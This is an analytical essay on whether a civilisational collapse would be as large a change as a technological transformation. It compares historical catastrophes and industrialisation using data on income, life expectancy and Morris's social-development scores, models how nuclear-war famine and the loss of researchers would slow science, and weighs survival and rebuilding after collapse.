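One could define the novelty of a state as its distance from the nearest state that people have already lived in. If income per person was once 5, a collapse to 5 has no novelty. If income has never been above 100, the novelty of the transformation equals its full size. Similarly, historians can describe societies of subsistence farmers in detail but have no record of a society whose members lived for 500 years. This difference in novelty is a serious objection to calling the two changes similar. Choosing a different λ doesn't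 remove it, because the collapse has zero novelty and the transformation has positive novelty on every scale in the family.

A defender of similarity can reply that survivors of an industrial world wouldn't be living in a past society, even if their income matched that of their ancestors. They would have crops that farmers had improved over thousands of years, and Baum and colleagues expect even the older varieties to yield considerably more than anything early farmers grew. They might also have libraries, and they could mine the ruins of cities for refined metal.

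In other ways they would be worse off than their ancestors. The most accessible fossil fuels and metal ores would be gone, along with much of the phosphorus used in fertiliser. Industrial farming might have left the soil salty or thin, and greenhouse gases would have changed the climate. Many survivors would have grown up in cities without learning to produce food. They would know that industry is possible, but some might reject it as the cause of the disaster.

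These differences show that a collapse would be somewhat novel, but not that it would be as novel as a transformation. Several would also fade, so a collapse that lasted for many generations would probably come to resemble the past more closely than it did at the start. Baum and colleagues expect that memories of the old world would weaken and that some crop varieties could die out, while soils would recover and the climate might drift back towards the conditions in which farming began. The missing fuels would not return, but their absence would affect the chances of rebuilding industry more than farmers' daily lives.

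How new a change is also depends on whose past it is compared with. Subsistence farming is familiar to the species but would be new to most city dwellers. It would be least new to people who already grow, hunt or gather their own food. Baum and colleagues think these people, who are now among the world's poorest, may be among the best off after a catastrophe. When the average income is 100, some people already live on something close to 5.

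In one respect, the collapse is the more novel of the two. Muehlhauser calls a catastrophe a "reverse industrial revolution" if it returns human well-being to its pre-industrial level, or lower, within a century or two. He finds no negative change of that size in recorded history, but the Industrial Revolution was a positive one. A collapse would thus be an unprecedented fall, though it would return people to fairly familiar conditions, while a second industrial revolution would lead to unfamiliar conditions through a kind of rise that has happened before. This helps the case for similarity only if the transformation is about as large as industrialisation was, because both the rise to Bostrom's posthuman condition and the condition itself would be unprecedented.

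## How large were past catastrophes beside past transformations?

History gives a partial test of whether catastrophes and technological transformations are similar in size. By most average measures, no recorded fall in living conditions comes close to the rise after about 1800. How much this proves depends on how good the figures are and on whether disasters in poor, separate societies are a guide to one in a rich, connected world.

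### Six measures over three thousand years

Muehlhauser charted six measures of well-being from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE to compare life before and after the Industrial Revolution. Two of them, war-making capacity and energy capture (all the food, fuel and raw materials that people take from their surroundings), rely on estimates by the historian Ian Morris. For these two, the table gives the Western scores from Morris's *Social Development* (2010), where the maximum is 250.

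| Measure | Before 1800 | In 2000 | Basis of the earlier figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 25 to 30 years | about 66 years | A slowly rising line through the range that historians give |
| GDP per head (1990 international dollars) | 90 to 200 | 6,539 | Estimates by the economist Brad DeLong |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | nearly everyone | much lower, after two centuries of decline | A gradual line up to 1820, when estimates begin |
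| Share of people living in a democracy | 0%, then 0.69% in 1800 | much higher | Zero by assumption, because the ratings begin in 1800 |
| Energy capture | 22 to 35 | 250 | Estimates for the most developed Western region |
| War-making capacity | 0.03 to 0.35 | 250 | Estimates for the most developed Western region |

Life expectancy changed by perhaps five years over the whole pre-industrial period, then rose by about 36 years. GDP per head reached 300 by 1850 and 679 by 1900, so more than 90% of the gain since 1800 came in the twentieth century. Muehlhauser found no other rise, and no fall, of remotely similar size in recorded history. The best other candidate he can think of is the adoption of farming, but it predates written records and he found too little data on well-being at the time.

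Some of the flatness before 1800 is there because he drew the early lines for life expectancy and poverty himself, so no disaster could show up in them. He acknowledges that real data would include downward spikes, though he believes life expectancy recovered quickly each time. The range of the estimates is stronger evidence, since every source he saw put regional life expectancy in the ancient and medieval world below 45, and the world average is now far above that.

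DeLong's income estimates fluctuate before 1800, which makes them a fairer test. Suppose one catastrophe had taken the whole world from the top of his pre-1800 range, 200, to the bottom, 90. The later rise from 200 to 6,539 would be about 58 times as large in absolute terms, but only 4.4 times as large on a logarithmic scale, which compares proportional changes.

### The deadliest events

Muehlhauser also estimated what share of the world's people died in the worst events lasting three decades or less. The Black Death of 1345–1353 killed about 9.7%, Genghis Khan's conquests 9.5%, and the An Lushan Rebellion in eighth-century China about 5.6%. The worst event since industrialisation was the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 3.3%, or 4.1% with the First World War included. The Second World War probably killed the most people in absolute terms, but it is only a small kink in the rising curve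 of world population. As far as he can tell, none of these events changed the long-run averages nearly as much as industrialisation did.

The percentages are less precise than they look. For the Black Death, he took the geometric mean of a low estimate of 20.9 million deaths and a high estimate of 68 million, or about 5% and 18% of the world's population. The high estimate includes 15 million deaths in Asia for which he found no direct evidence. If the high estimate were correct, he would be wrong that there is no precedent for a rapid loss of more than 10%.

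Even a loss of 18% is a proportional distance of only 0.2. The growth in world population from 1835, when Bostrom says it reached one billion, to when he was writing is a distance of 1.9.

### The decline after Rome

The three-decade limit excludes slow declines such as the fall of the western Roman Empire, but Morris's index of social development gives a rough measure of that fall. He defines social development as a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment to get things done, and says that a high score implies nothing about moral worth or happiness. The index adds up scores for energy capture, organisation (with the size of the largest city as a proxy), war-making capacity and information technology.

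| Change in the Western score | From | To | Difference in level | Proportional distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline from Rome's height, 100 to 700 CE | 43.30 | 28.47 | 14.83 | 0.42 |
| Rise from that low, 700 to 2000 | 28.47 | 906.37 | 877.90 | 3.46 |
| Industrial part of the rise, 1800 to 2000 | 50.63 | 906.37 | 855.74 | 2.88 |

The West lost about a third of its score after Rome's height and did not pass the Roman level again until the eighteenth century. The rise between 1800 and 2000 was 58 times as large as that decline in absolute terms and about seven times as large proportionally. Other setbacks were smaller. The score fell by 8% between 1300 and 1000 BCE, when the Bronze Age kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean collapsed. It fell by 11% in the fourteenth century, the time of the Black Death, and had recovered by 1500.

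The total depends heavily on how Morris combines the four scores. War-making and information technology together supply 500 of the 906 points in 2000 but less than one point in 1800. Energy capture alone gives a less extreme contrast in absolute terms, having fallen by 19% after Rome and risen sixfold after 1800. But on the organisation score, which is based on the size of the largest city, the decline after Rome and the industrial transformation were fairly similar in size. The score had fallen to an eighth of its Roman value by 700, and it rose about 19-fold between 1800 and 2000. Those are proportional distances of 2.1 and 2.9.

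Morris says his scores are "bound to be wrong" but thinks the error is probably below 10% and definitely below 20%. If Rome's score should be 20% lower and the score for 700 should be 20% higher, the decline almost disappears. If the score for 1800 should be 20% higher and the score for 2000 should be 20% lower, there is still a twelvefold rise. The evidence for a large transformation is therefore much firmer than the evidence for the size of the decline.

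The scores also understate local collapses, because Morris rates only the most developed part of each region, which he calls its core, and an area that collapses badly enough is no longer counted. The Western core extended to Italy between about 250 BCE and 250 CE, then lay at the eastern end of the Mediterranean until about 1400. The Western score for 700 CE therefore describes the area around Egypt, Iraq and Greece, and what happened in Italy or Britain doesn't affect it.

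The decline is smaller still if China is included. Morris also scores an Eastern core, which overtook the Western one in the sixth century. At the dates he gives, the higher of the two scores fell from 43.3 in 100 CE to 34.8 in 500, and had risen to 38.9 by 700. The world's most developed society was therefore about 20% less developed at the low point, compared with 34% for the West alone.

### The Black Death and English wages

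A catastrophe can also raise average wages. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate productivity in England from 1250 to 1870 using data on wages and population. Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved the population. Real wages rose substantially because there were fewer workers for the same amount of land. When the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels.

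Their simplest model describes this with one equation:

w = φ + a − αl,

where w, a and l are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and the number of workers, and φ is a constant. The number α measures how strongly a shortage of workers raises wages. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated it at 0.70 by comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, on the assumption that the Black Death caused most of the change between them. They skipped the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their level before the plague.

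In the model, with α at 0.70 and productivity unchanged, halving the number of workers, as the plagues did, raises wages by about 62%. Total output falls by only 19%, because the survivors each have more land and can farm the best of it. The plagues were therefore a loss measured by population or output, but wages alone might make England's later Middle Ages look like a period of successful development.

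The wage gains were temporary. Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity did not grow before about 1600, then grew by about 2% a decade until 1800 and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. By 1850 it was nearly double its level in 1500.

These dates make it less clear that there was a single sharp break. Productivity began to grow two centuries before the averages in Muehlhauser's charts turn upward, a delay partly explained by population growth, which held wages down. The economic historian Gregory Clark thinks one could defend 1600, 1800 or even 1860 as the true break. Whichever date is right, a comparison with the Black Death is between a process that lasted centuries and an epidemic that lasted eight years.

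### When technology produced more people instead of richer ones

In *A Farewell to Alms*, Clark (2006) argues that the English pattern held everywhere before 1800. Better technology allowed the population to grow until income per person fell back to its earlier level. On his account, income varied between societies and periods but had no upward trend, so the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person of 100,000 BC. He also argues that war, disorder and bad sanitation raised living standards by keeping the population down, while peace and public health lowered them.

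Average income may not reflect a transformation at all, just as it may not reflect a catastrophe. If Clark is right, the adoption of farming did not raise income per person and may have lowered it, but it was an enormous change in terms of population. Bostrom estimates that about 5 million people were alive ten thousand years ago and 200 million in the year 1. That fortyfold rise is a proportional distance of 3.7, nearly twice the distance from one billion people in 1835 to 6.6 billion when he wrote.

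Energy capture also rose long before industry. Morris's Western score increased about sixfold between 10,000 BCE and the height of Rome. Clark's claim that material life did not improve can still be true, because energy capture includes fodder for working animals and materials for large buildings. A society can use much more energy without most of its members eating better or living longer.

The historical comparison therefore works best for industrialisation and for measures of how well the average person lives. Even there, the change varies greatly between places. Clark estimates that living standards in the richest countries had risen to 10 to 20 times the world average of 1800, but he thinks material consumption in Malawi and Tanzania was below that of the average pre-industrial society.

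### Twentieth-century growth and climate damage

Bostrom compares economic growth in the twentieth century with the projected harm from climate change. World GDP grew by some 3,700% over the century, and GDP per head by some 860%. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change for the British government, estimated that unchecked warming would reduce welfare by as much as a permanent cut of 5% to 20% in consumption per head. Bostrom calls this a huge harm in absolute terms, but expects other influences on growth to far outweigh it during this century.

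The rise in GDP per head is a proportional distance of 2.3, and a cut of 20% is a distance of 0.2, about a tenth as much. The cut looks more serious when measured in level. If income per head was 100 in 1900 and 960 in 2000, a 20% cut from the 2000 figure removes 192, which is almost twice the income of 1900 and more than a fifth of the century's gain. This reverses the usual effect of the two scales, because the loss starts from a much higher level than the gain.

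Only a cut of about 90% would cancel the century's growth. Damage three times Stern's upper figure would still be smaller than the growth on either scale, so the comparison doesn't depend on the exact estimate.

Bostrom's conclusion depends on growth continuing and on climate models not needing radical revision. Past growth shows how much an economy can gain in a century, but a catastrophe severe enough to halt development would also remove the future growth that was supposed to outweigh the damage. The Stern estimate expresses climate damage as a steady loss in an economy that otherwise keeps going, so it is a poor guide to the size of a collapse.

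### What the averages hide

The European conquest of the Americas after 1492, and the diseases that came with it, were close to a total catastrophe for many societies there. Muehlhauser's table leaves this out because the deaths accumulated over centuries, and he set a three-decade limit. In a note, he lists it among the worst disasters excluded by that limit and adds that estimates of the population before the conquest vary hugely.

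The death of an entire people may barely change world averages. Later averages leave out the dead, so if their incomes and lifespans were typical, average income stays the same and life expectancy dips only while the deaths are occurring. Growth elsewhere can soon offset the fall in world population.

A disaster might also have prevented a transformation. Muehlhauser calls this an "invisible" trajectory change, since no chart would show it. The ancient Mediterranean world, for example, had a working steam engine and a geared device for calculating the phases of the moon. If some disaster stopped an industrial revolution that was about to begin there, people lost many centuries of industrial living standards.

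He doubts that this happened, because historians generally think an industrial revolution required several conditions at once, and he sees little sign that all of them were met. It is more plausible on some of the explanations Clark surveys. Clark sorts explanations of the Industrial Revolution into three types, and on two of them it might have come thousands of years later or never. If its timing depended that much on chance, an earlier disaster could have delayed it. But this shows only that an unseen delay was possible, and nobody has identified one.

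A catastrophe could also help cause a transformation. Some historians argue that the Black Death led to changes in society that eventually produced the Renaissance, modern science and industry. Muehlhauser considers this possible but highly speculative. Bouscasse and colleagues mention that serfdom collapsed after the plague as landlords competed for workers, and they list the decline of feudalism among the plausible causes of later growth. But they find no productivity growth for about 250 years after the Black Death, so any effect must have been slow and indirect.

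Past collapses were local, which further limits the evidence. While the Western score declined after the fall of Rome, the Eastern score recovered and then rose, and the West later had other advanced societies to trade with and learn from. A global collapse would leave no such society, so the record can't show how far conditions would fall if every region declined at once. It also can't include an extinction, because nobody would have been left to keep records.

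Average income also had less room to fall in earlier societies. Muehlhauser cites research suggesting that before industrialisation it stayed between subsistence and about three times that level, even at the height of the Roman Empire. A fall from three times subsistence to subsistence is a proportional distance of 1.1. Income could not stay much below subsistence for long, because people would starve until the remaining land could feed the survivors.

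Income could fall much further from its level in 2000 than it did in past catastrophes. DeLong estimates that world income per head in 2000 was about 33 times its highest pre-industrial level. A collapse back to that level would be as large, in proportion, as the rise it reversed. The small size of past falls is therefore weak evidence about how large a future fall could be.

It is better evidence about how hard such a fall is to start. Two world wars and the 1918 influenza did not push average living conditions back to their pre-industrial level. But on Muehlhauser's figures, even the First World War and the influenza together killed only about 4% of the world's people, so the industrial world has not yet faced a disaster as deadly as the Black Death.

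## How severe must a catastrophe be to halt science?

No recorded disaster has stopped science worldwide, so history doesn't show how severe one would have to be. We can instead consider what research needs. People can do research only if others grow enough food for them. They also need energy, equipment, training, records of earlier work and funding, and some of these would fail long before others.

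### What research depends on

If each food producer can feed *f* people, including themselves, the share of people free to do other work is 1 − 1/*f*. When *f* is 4, that share is three-quarters. A catastrophe that cut *f* to 1.25 would still leave a fifth of people free, and a cut to 1.01 would leave about one in a hundred. About one person in a thousand is a researcher today, so the food surplus would be too small to support that share of researchers only if *f* fell very close to 1, or if a famine left too little food for the people still alive. A famine could come quickly, since world food stocks would last about three-quarters of a year, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), a submission to a United Nations panel.

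Electricity would fail much sooner. A modern laboratory stops working when the grid fails, and Jehn considers large, long-lasting blackouts highly likely after a nuclear war. But a blackout would end only some kinds of research. Astronomers and mathematicians worked for centuries with daylight, candles and firewood. A lack of energy would stop work like theirs only if survivors needed all their fuel and working hours to stay warm and fed.

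Of the things science depends on, supply chains can fail with the least damage. If only one factory makes a chemical or component, losing that factory stops every experiment that needs the product, even though the world has lost only a tiny part of its industry. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, the security scholar Nick Ritchie examines how even a "limited" nuclear exchange could cause failures in food, water, power, trade and finance far from any explosion. Researchers who lost their suppliers could still turn to other questions or use worse equipment, so this kind of damage would narrow research well before ending it.

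Some researchers would survive unless a catastrophe killed almost everyone. If one person in a thousand is a researcher, the world has about eight million, and a plague that killed 99% of people at random would leave 80,000. A small field with 500 experts would have about five left. Deaths in a war would not be random, however, partly because universities tend to be in cities. According to Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), the report of a meeting of scientists and policy experts, the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed or wounded many medical staff. If survivors trained no successors for about forty years, roughly the length of a career, many practical skills would be lost.

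Written knowledge would survive most sudden disasters, because many libraries hold copies of the same basic textbooks. It would be lost only if nearly all of those copies were destroyed or neglected for generations. Digital records are more fragile. Without electricity and working computers, survivors could read the old books but not much of the recent research.

Institutions don't stop funding research at a fixed level of damage, so a government may stop after a mild disaster or continue through a severe one. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, lists mass displacement, hoarding and curbs on civil liberties among the possible effects of a nuclear war. Any of these could make a country unwilling to fund research it could still afford.

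### How losing researchers slows growth

Between the first broken supply chains and the loss of the food surplus, there is a wide range of damage in which science would slow down but continue. A standard equation from the economist Charles Jones gives a rough idea of how much:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ.

Here A is the stock of knowledge, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how much existing knowledge helps or hinders further discovery. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, δ L^λ A^(φ−1).

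In the simplest case, λ and φ are both 1, and the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. If knowledge grows by 1% a year and a catastrophe kills 90% of researchers, growth falls to 0.1%.

| Researchers lost | Growth if λ = 1 | Time for knowledge to double | Growth if λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 69 years | 1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 690 years | 0.32% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 6,900 years | 0.1% |
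| 99.9% | 0.001% | 69,000 years | 0.03% |

Scientific knowledge keeps growing as long as any researchers remain. But at 0.01% a year, a century of work adds only 1% to what people know, and few would object to calling that an effective end of science. How severe a catastrophe must be to halt science therefore depends partly on how slow growth must be to count as a halt.

Jones thinks φ is below 1, because the number of researchers has grown greatly without a matching rise in the growth rate. In that case, losing knowledge makes growth faster for a while. If φ is 0 and survivors lose half of existing knowledge, the growth rate doubles for any given number of researchers. The survivors would still be worse off, because they would start with less knowledge.

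The equation leaves out forgetting, which matters more after a catastrophe. If people forget 0.2% of knowledge each year, researchers have to add 1.2% for it to grow by 1%. If 90% of researchers die, the rest add only 0.12%, which is less than people forget, so knowledge shrinks. With these illustrative figures, knowledge stops growing once 83% of researchers are gone. Forgetting would probably also speed up as specialities lost their last members, which would lower the threshold.

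Destruction alone can therefore halt science either by removing the surplus that supports researchers or by leaving so few of them that they forget more than they discover. Each would take a disaster far deadlier than any in Muehlhauser's list.

### Nuclear war

Nuclear war is the best-studied candidate. The explosions would kill many people directly, but in the largest estimates most of the deaths come from famine. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and the soot would block sunlight for years. Scientists first described this "nuclear winter" in the early 1980s.

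The main famine estimate that Jehn discusses comes from a 2022 model of the world's food system. The modellers used a climate model to work out how six amounts of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes, would change temperature, rainfall and sunlight. They fed these changes into models of fisheries and of four crops (maize, rice, soybeans and wheat). They assumed that international food trade stops and that people eat all the stored food in the first year. The last column of the table gives the number of people who would have no food by the end of the second year if everyone else received 1,911 kilocalories a day and half of the grain now fed to livestock went to people instead.

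| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

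The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. The last describes attacks on the United States, Russia, China and four other countries. The modellers used food and population data for 2010, when the countries they covered had 6.7 billion people, so the wars in the last two rows would put about 37% and 80% of humanity at risk of starvation. Some people may be counted in both of the last two columns, because the modellers did not subtract direct deaths from the number who needed food.

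If researchers died at the same rate as everyone else, the largest war would cut the growth of knowledge from 1% a year to about 0.2%. But the cooling would be worst at high northern latitudes, where many research centres are. In that war, available food would fall by at least 94% in the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain, compared with 65% in India. Australia would still have enough, mainly because its wheat would still grow well. If research survived only in places that now have 1% of the world's researchers, knowledge would grow by 0.01% a year.

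The largest war in the study might nearly halt science for a time, even though more than a billion people could survive it. In the smallest, the loss of researchers would barely slow science. A war that produces 47 million tonnes of soot falls between the two. It would cut the available food by about 80% in the United States and China, while France would have slightly more than before if it fed half of its livestock grain to people.

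### How good are these estimates?

The amount of soot is the most disputed input. Jehn reports that estimates of how well modern cities would burn vary so widely that nuclear winter could be anything from impossible to certain. Scientists at Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, have found much milder effects, but Jehn says others cannot easily get the data and code to reproduce their calculations. The studies that predict severe cooling also have weaknesses, because they come from a small number of researchers, many use the same underlying simulations, and critics think their assumptions are too pessimistic.

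Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design US warheads tend to doubt it. Ross thinks institutional interests help explain this split, since severe cooling would make a nuclear first strike self-defeating. These interests are a reason to check the calculations closely, but they don't show whose soot estimates are right.

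Large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 provide some physical evidence for the mechanism the models predict. Sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it high into the stratosphere, where it lasted for months. But those fires produced at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 250 times less than the smallest war in the table would, and they provide little evidence of how much soot a burning city would produce.

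The National Academies did no modelling of their own and did not estimate deaths. They found large uncertainties at every step from explosion to famine, especially in how fires behave and how people respond, and noted that these accumulate. Their review also suggests that the worst case in the table is too large. Some earlier studies assumed that countries would fire their whole arsenals, but the committee thought about half was more likely. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, compared with 4,400 in the 2022 model. If soot were proportional to the number of warheads, 2,000 would produce about 68 million tonnes, still more than any of the modelled wars between India and Pakistan. Soot may not be proportional, though, because some targets contain much less to burn than others.

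The assumptions about food matter almost as much as the amount of soot. The modellers calculated that if people ate all the grain now fed to livestock, wasted no food at home and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The estimate of 2.5 billion deaths in that row therefore depends on trade and politics as well as harvests. Jehn cites other research in which continued trade and rapid adaptation, including emergency foods such as seaweed and protein grown in bioreactors, might prevent all of the famine deaths. A group that studies such foods contributed to his submission, which is some reason for caution. He also cites work suggesting that even a small nuclear war would severely disrupt trade.

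Other omissions make the estimates too optimistic. The 2022 model leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, and Jehn cites a finding that losing fertiliser, pesticides and similar supplies could cut farm production by up to 70%. Nobody has calibrated crop models for such dim light, though trials in growth chambers are under way.

More recent assessments have not narrowed the range. Participants in the 2026 Pugwash workshop heard that some models predict staple crops in the Nordic countries would fail almost completely for up to five years. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), an announcement of a Stanford lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, reports that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from none to everyone on Earth. Toon, who worked on the 2022 model, thinks that environmental damage and social breakdown together could kill ten times as many people as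 the explosions. A panel of 21 scientists will report in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN disarmament office (UNODA).

### How survivors would live

On the 2022 figures, between 1.0 and 1.4 billion people would survive the largest war, depending on how much the direct and famine deaths overlap. The war would undo most or all of the population growth since 1835. This fall in population is a proportional distance of 1.6 to 1.9, eight or nine times the high estimate for the Black Death.

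Most survivors would eat less, and their diet would be less varied. The model's ration of 1,911 kilocalories a day is a third below the average supply in 2010. Meat, dairy, eggs and fish provided 18% of calories then, but many farmers would have to slaughter animals they couldn't feed. Something similar happened on a small scale after Tambora erupted in 1815, when farmers in New England sold their livestock and people ate fish they had previously refused.

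Energy use is harder to predict because it depends on whether anyone can keep power stations and fuel supplies going. If survivors had only firewood, animals and their own muscles, Morris's scores suggest that people in the richest regions would use about 90% less energy than they do now. Countries that escaped bombing could keep some of their power stations running, but many would have trouble importing fuel and spare parts, and some ports would freeze. Jehn cites a study in which deeper frost damages drinking-water systems across much of the northern hemisphere.

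Life expectancy would collapse at first. If 80% of people died over two years and that death rate continued, a person could expect to live little more than a year. Once the famine ended, life expectancy would rise again, perhaps to between the pre-industrial level of 25 to 30 years and the 2000 level of 66. Survivors would still know that boiling water prevents disease, and they could do it without industry. They would need industry to make vaccines and antibiotics, and Pugwash expects shortages of medicines and medical equipment to last several years.

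By any of these measures, life for most people would be very different from life today. Yet research might continue in a few places, which suggests that a catastrophe would have to be even worse to halt all science by destruction alone.

### Could science halt and leave life much the same?

Premise 4 is that a catastrophe severe enough to stop science is itself a large break. The basic reason to believe it is that people who still lived roughly as they do now would have spare food and energy, as well as schools and libraries, so they could support research. They could support some even in much worse conditions, since people did important research in the seventeenth century, when average income, on DeLong's figures, was at most a thirty-third of its level in 2000. Incomes would have to fall to around that level or lower across the whole world before nobody could pay for science.

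But a society that could support research won't necessarily do it. Bouscasse and colleagues found no productivity growth in England between 1250 and about 1600, although the country had enough surplus to support a church, an army and an aristocracy. So a disaster might end technical progress without destroying a society's surplus.

This could happen through a ban. Suppose a virus escapes from a laboratory and kills 1% of humanity, less than a third of the share that died in the 1918 influenza. Frightened governments impose a lasting ban on all scientific research. After a few years, most people live much as they did before. The argument fails whether we say the disaster or the ban stopped science. If the disaster did, premise 4 is false, and if the ban did, premise 3 is false, because no severe catastrophe stopped science.

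A ban of this kind is possible but unlikely to follow from any one disaster. It would have to cover every field, because a ban on virology alone would leave physicists and engineers at work. It would also have to cover every country, including those that could gain an advantage by ignoring it. After a pandemic, many people would want more research to prevent the next one. In the simplest version of Jones's equation, knowledge would still grow by 0.1% a year even if a ban removed 90% of researchers.

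Life might not stay the same under the ban either. Baum and colleagues describe a status quo future in which technological progress offsets environmental damage, so that population stays about the same size. Without such progress, people would have only existing technology to deal with exhausted mines, new crop diseases and drug-resistant bacteria. Conditions could then worsen over generations, although that technology might be good enough to delay this for a long time.

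A repressive world government could enforce a ban on scientific research that separate countries would break. A disaster might help such a government take power if frightened people accepted emergency rule that never ended. Income, population and life expectancy might barely change, but the share of people living in a democracy, one of Muehlhauser's six measures, would fall to zero. Many people would regard that as an enormous loss, though someone who already lives under a dictatorship might notice little difference. Whether this scenario counts as a large break therefore depends on the measure. On purely material measures, it is a counterexample to premise 4.

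The loss of a few research centres would be less likely to halt science. If a disaster destroyed places with 20% of the world's researchers, growth would fall from 1% to 0.8%. It could fall further if those places made equipment that everyone else needed. But a world whose farms, factories and universities were otherwise intact could rebuild the centres within decades, and most fields could carry on in the meantime. To halt science everywhere, the disaster would have to destroy something that every field needs and nobody can replace, and it is hard to think of anything like that whose loss wouldn't also disrupt ordinary life.

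The central inference is therefore strong for halts caused by destruction, but weaker for halts caused by political reactions. The importance of these exceptions depends on the number of moderate disasters. If each has a 1% chance of leading to a lasting worldwide halt, one such disaster hardly affects the argument, but ten give about a 10% chance of at least one halt, and a hundred give about 63%. Over thousands of years, moderate disasters will be far more common than collapses, so even a small chance that each leads to a lasting ban could add up to a serious exception.

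## Would a collapse last long enough to shape the long-term future?

Even a collapse that ended research everywhere for centuries might make little difference to the long-term future if the survivors' descendants rebuilt what people had lost, because it would only have delayed civilisation. For this reason, Bostrom calls a recoverable collapse a small misstep for mankind. He says that extinction and other existential catastrophes differ in kind because humanity could not recover from them, but adds that we should perhaps regard both as unimaginably bad. His distinction concerns the path civilisation takes, and doesn't make a collapse any less terrible for those who live through it.

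### Delays and horizons

Suppose a collapse sets civilisation back by 1,000 years. If civilisation would otherwise have lasted only another 1,000 years, the setback takes up its entire future. Over 10,000 years it takes up 10% of the time, and over a million years 0.1%. A transformation that begins soon and never ends would take up nearly all of the million years, so over that period the two changes seem very different in size.

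The transformation also matters less in the long term if people would eventually have made the breakthrough anyway. Delaying it by 1,000 years then makes about as much difference as bringing it forward by 1,000 years. It is fair to contrast a brief collapse with a permanent transformation only if the transformation might otherwise never have happened.

Whether a delay fades also depends on how growth ends. Baum and colleagues compare a civilisation that grows exponentially with one that follows the same curve some time later. Suppose both double in size every century, and a collapse delays one by 1,000 years. While both are growing, the delayed civilisation is about a thousandth the size of the other. It catches up completely if growth stops at a fixed maximum size, but stays that much smaller permanently if growth stops on a fixed date.

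Growth probably wouldn't last long enough for the fixed date to matter. Both civilisations would reach physical limits well within a million years if they kept growing at anything like today's rate. A single collapse would then probably cause only a delay, provided that people recover and the collapse doesn't lower those limits.

### Would enough people survive?

A collapse that led to extinction would be permanent. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) looks at three disasters and considers how likely humanity would be to die out within about a generation. By collapse she means that nearly all of the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power and government, fail at once for more than six months.

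| People killed at the start | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

The largest nuclear war in the 2022 food model would leave somewhat more people alive than her middle case.

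Rodriguez expects survivors to have a "grace period" of one to ten years, when they could live on stored food while they learned to farm, fish and hunt. She takes the term from *The Knowledge*, Lewis Dartnell's guide to rebuilding civilisation. Her range fits the earlier estimate that world food stocks would last a tenth of the population about seven and a half years if none of the food spoiled.

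Learning to live off the land can be hard. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition slowly died in the Arctic because they didn't know the hunting techniques that let the Inuit thrive there. But Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, who already have many of the skills they would need. Even if half of humanity died and critical systems failed, she expects more than 50 million people to have the knowledge and resources to feed themselves.

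Rodriguez also points out that survivors would live in many separate groups, all of which would have to die out for humanity to go extinct. Suppose eight million people survive and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. With 800 groups of 10,000 people, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it is 45%, and with eight groups of a million it is 92%, but she finds it implausible that groups so large would face such a high risk. These figures hold only if the groups' fates are independent, and she acknowledges that any correlation would make extinction more likely. If there were a 5% chance of a disaster that no group could survive, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were.

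Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. Far fewer people could in principle repopulate the Earth. Baum and colleagues cite estimates of the minimum viable population ranging from 150 to 40,000, and they note that bands of perhaps 70 people may have founded the original populations of the Americas and Polynesia. But the survivors would have to live close enough to have children together, so a thousand people in scattered bunkers might contribute little to later generations.

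Rodriguez calls her analysis a first step. She spent five to ten hours on the section about survival without food, water and power systems, and relied on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews. She also sets aside the possibility that survivors stagnate for centuries or suffer another catastrophe. Her work gives some reason to think that most collapses wouldn't soon kill everyone, but the survivors may still fail to rebuild.

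### How long rebuilding might take

The video channel A Happier World summarises the chapter on collapse in MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. If a disaster killed 99% of people, 80 million would be left, about as many as were alive in 2500 BC. Unlike people then, the survivors would have libraries, buildings and machines they could take apart and copy, and some might be engineers or chemists. The summary concludes that they would probably industrialise again, although getting back to today's level could take centuries.

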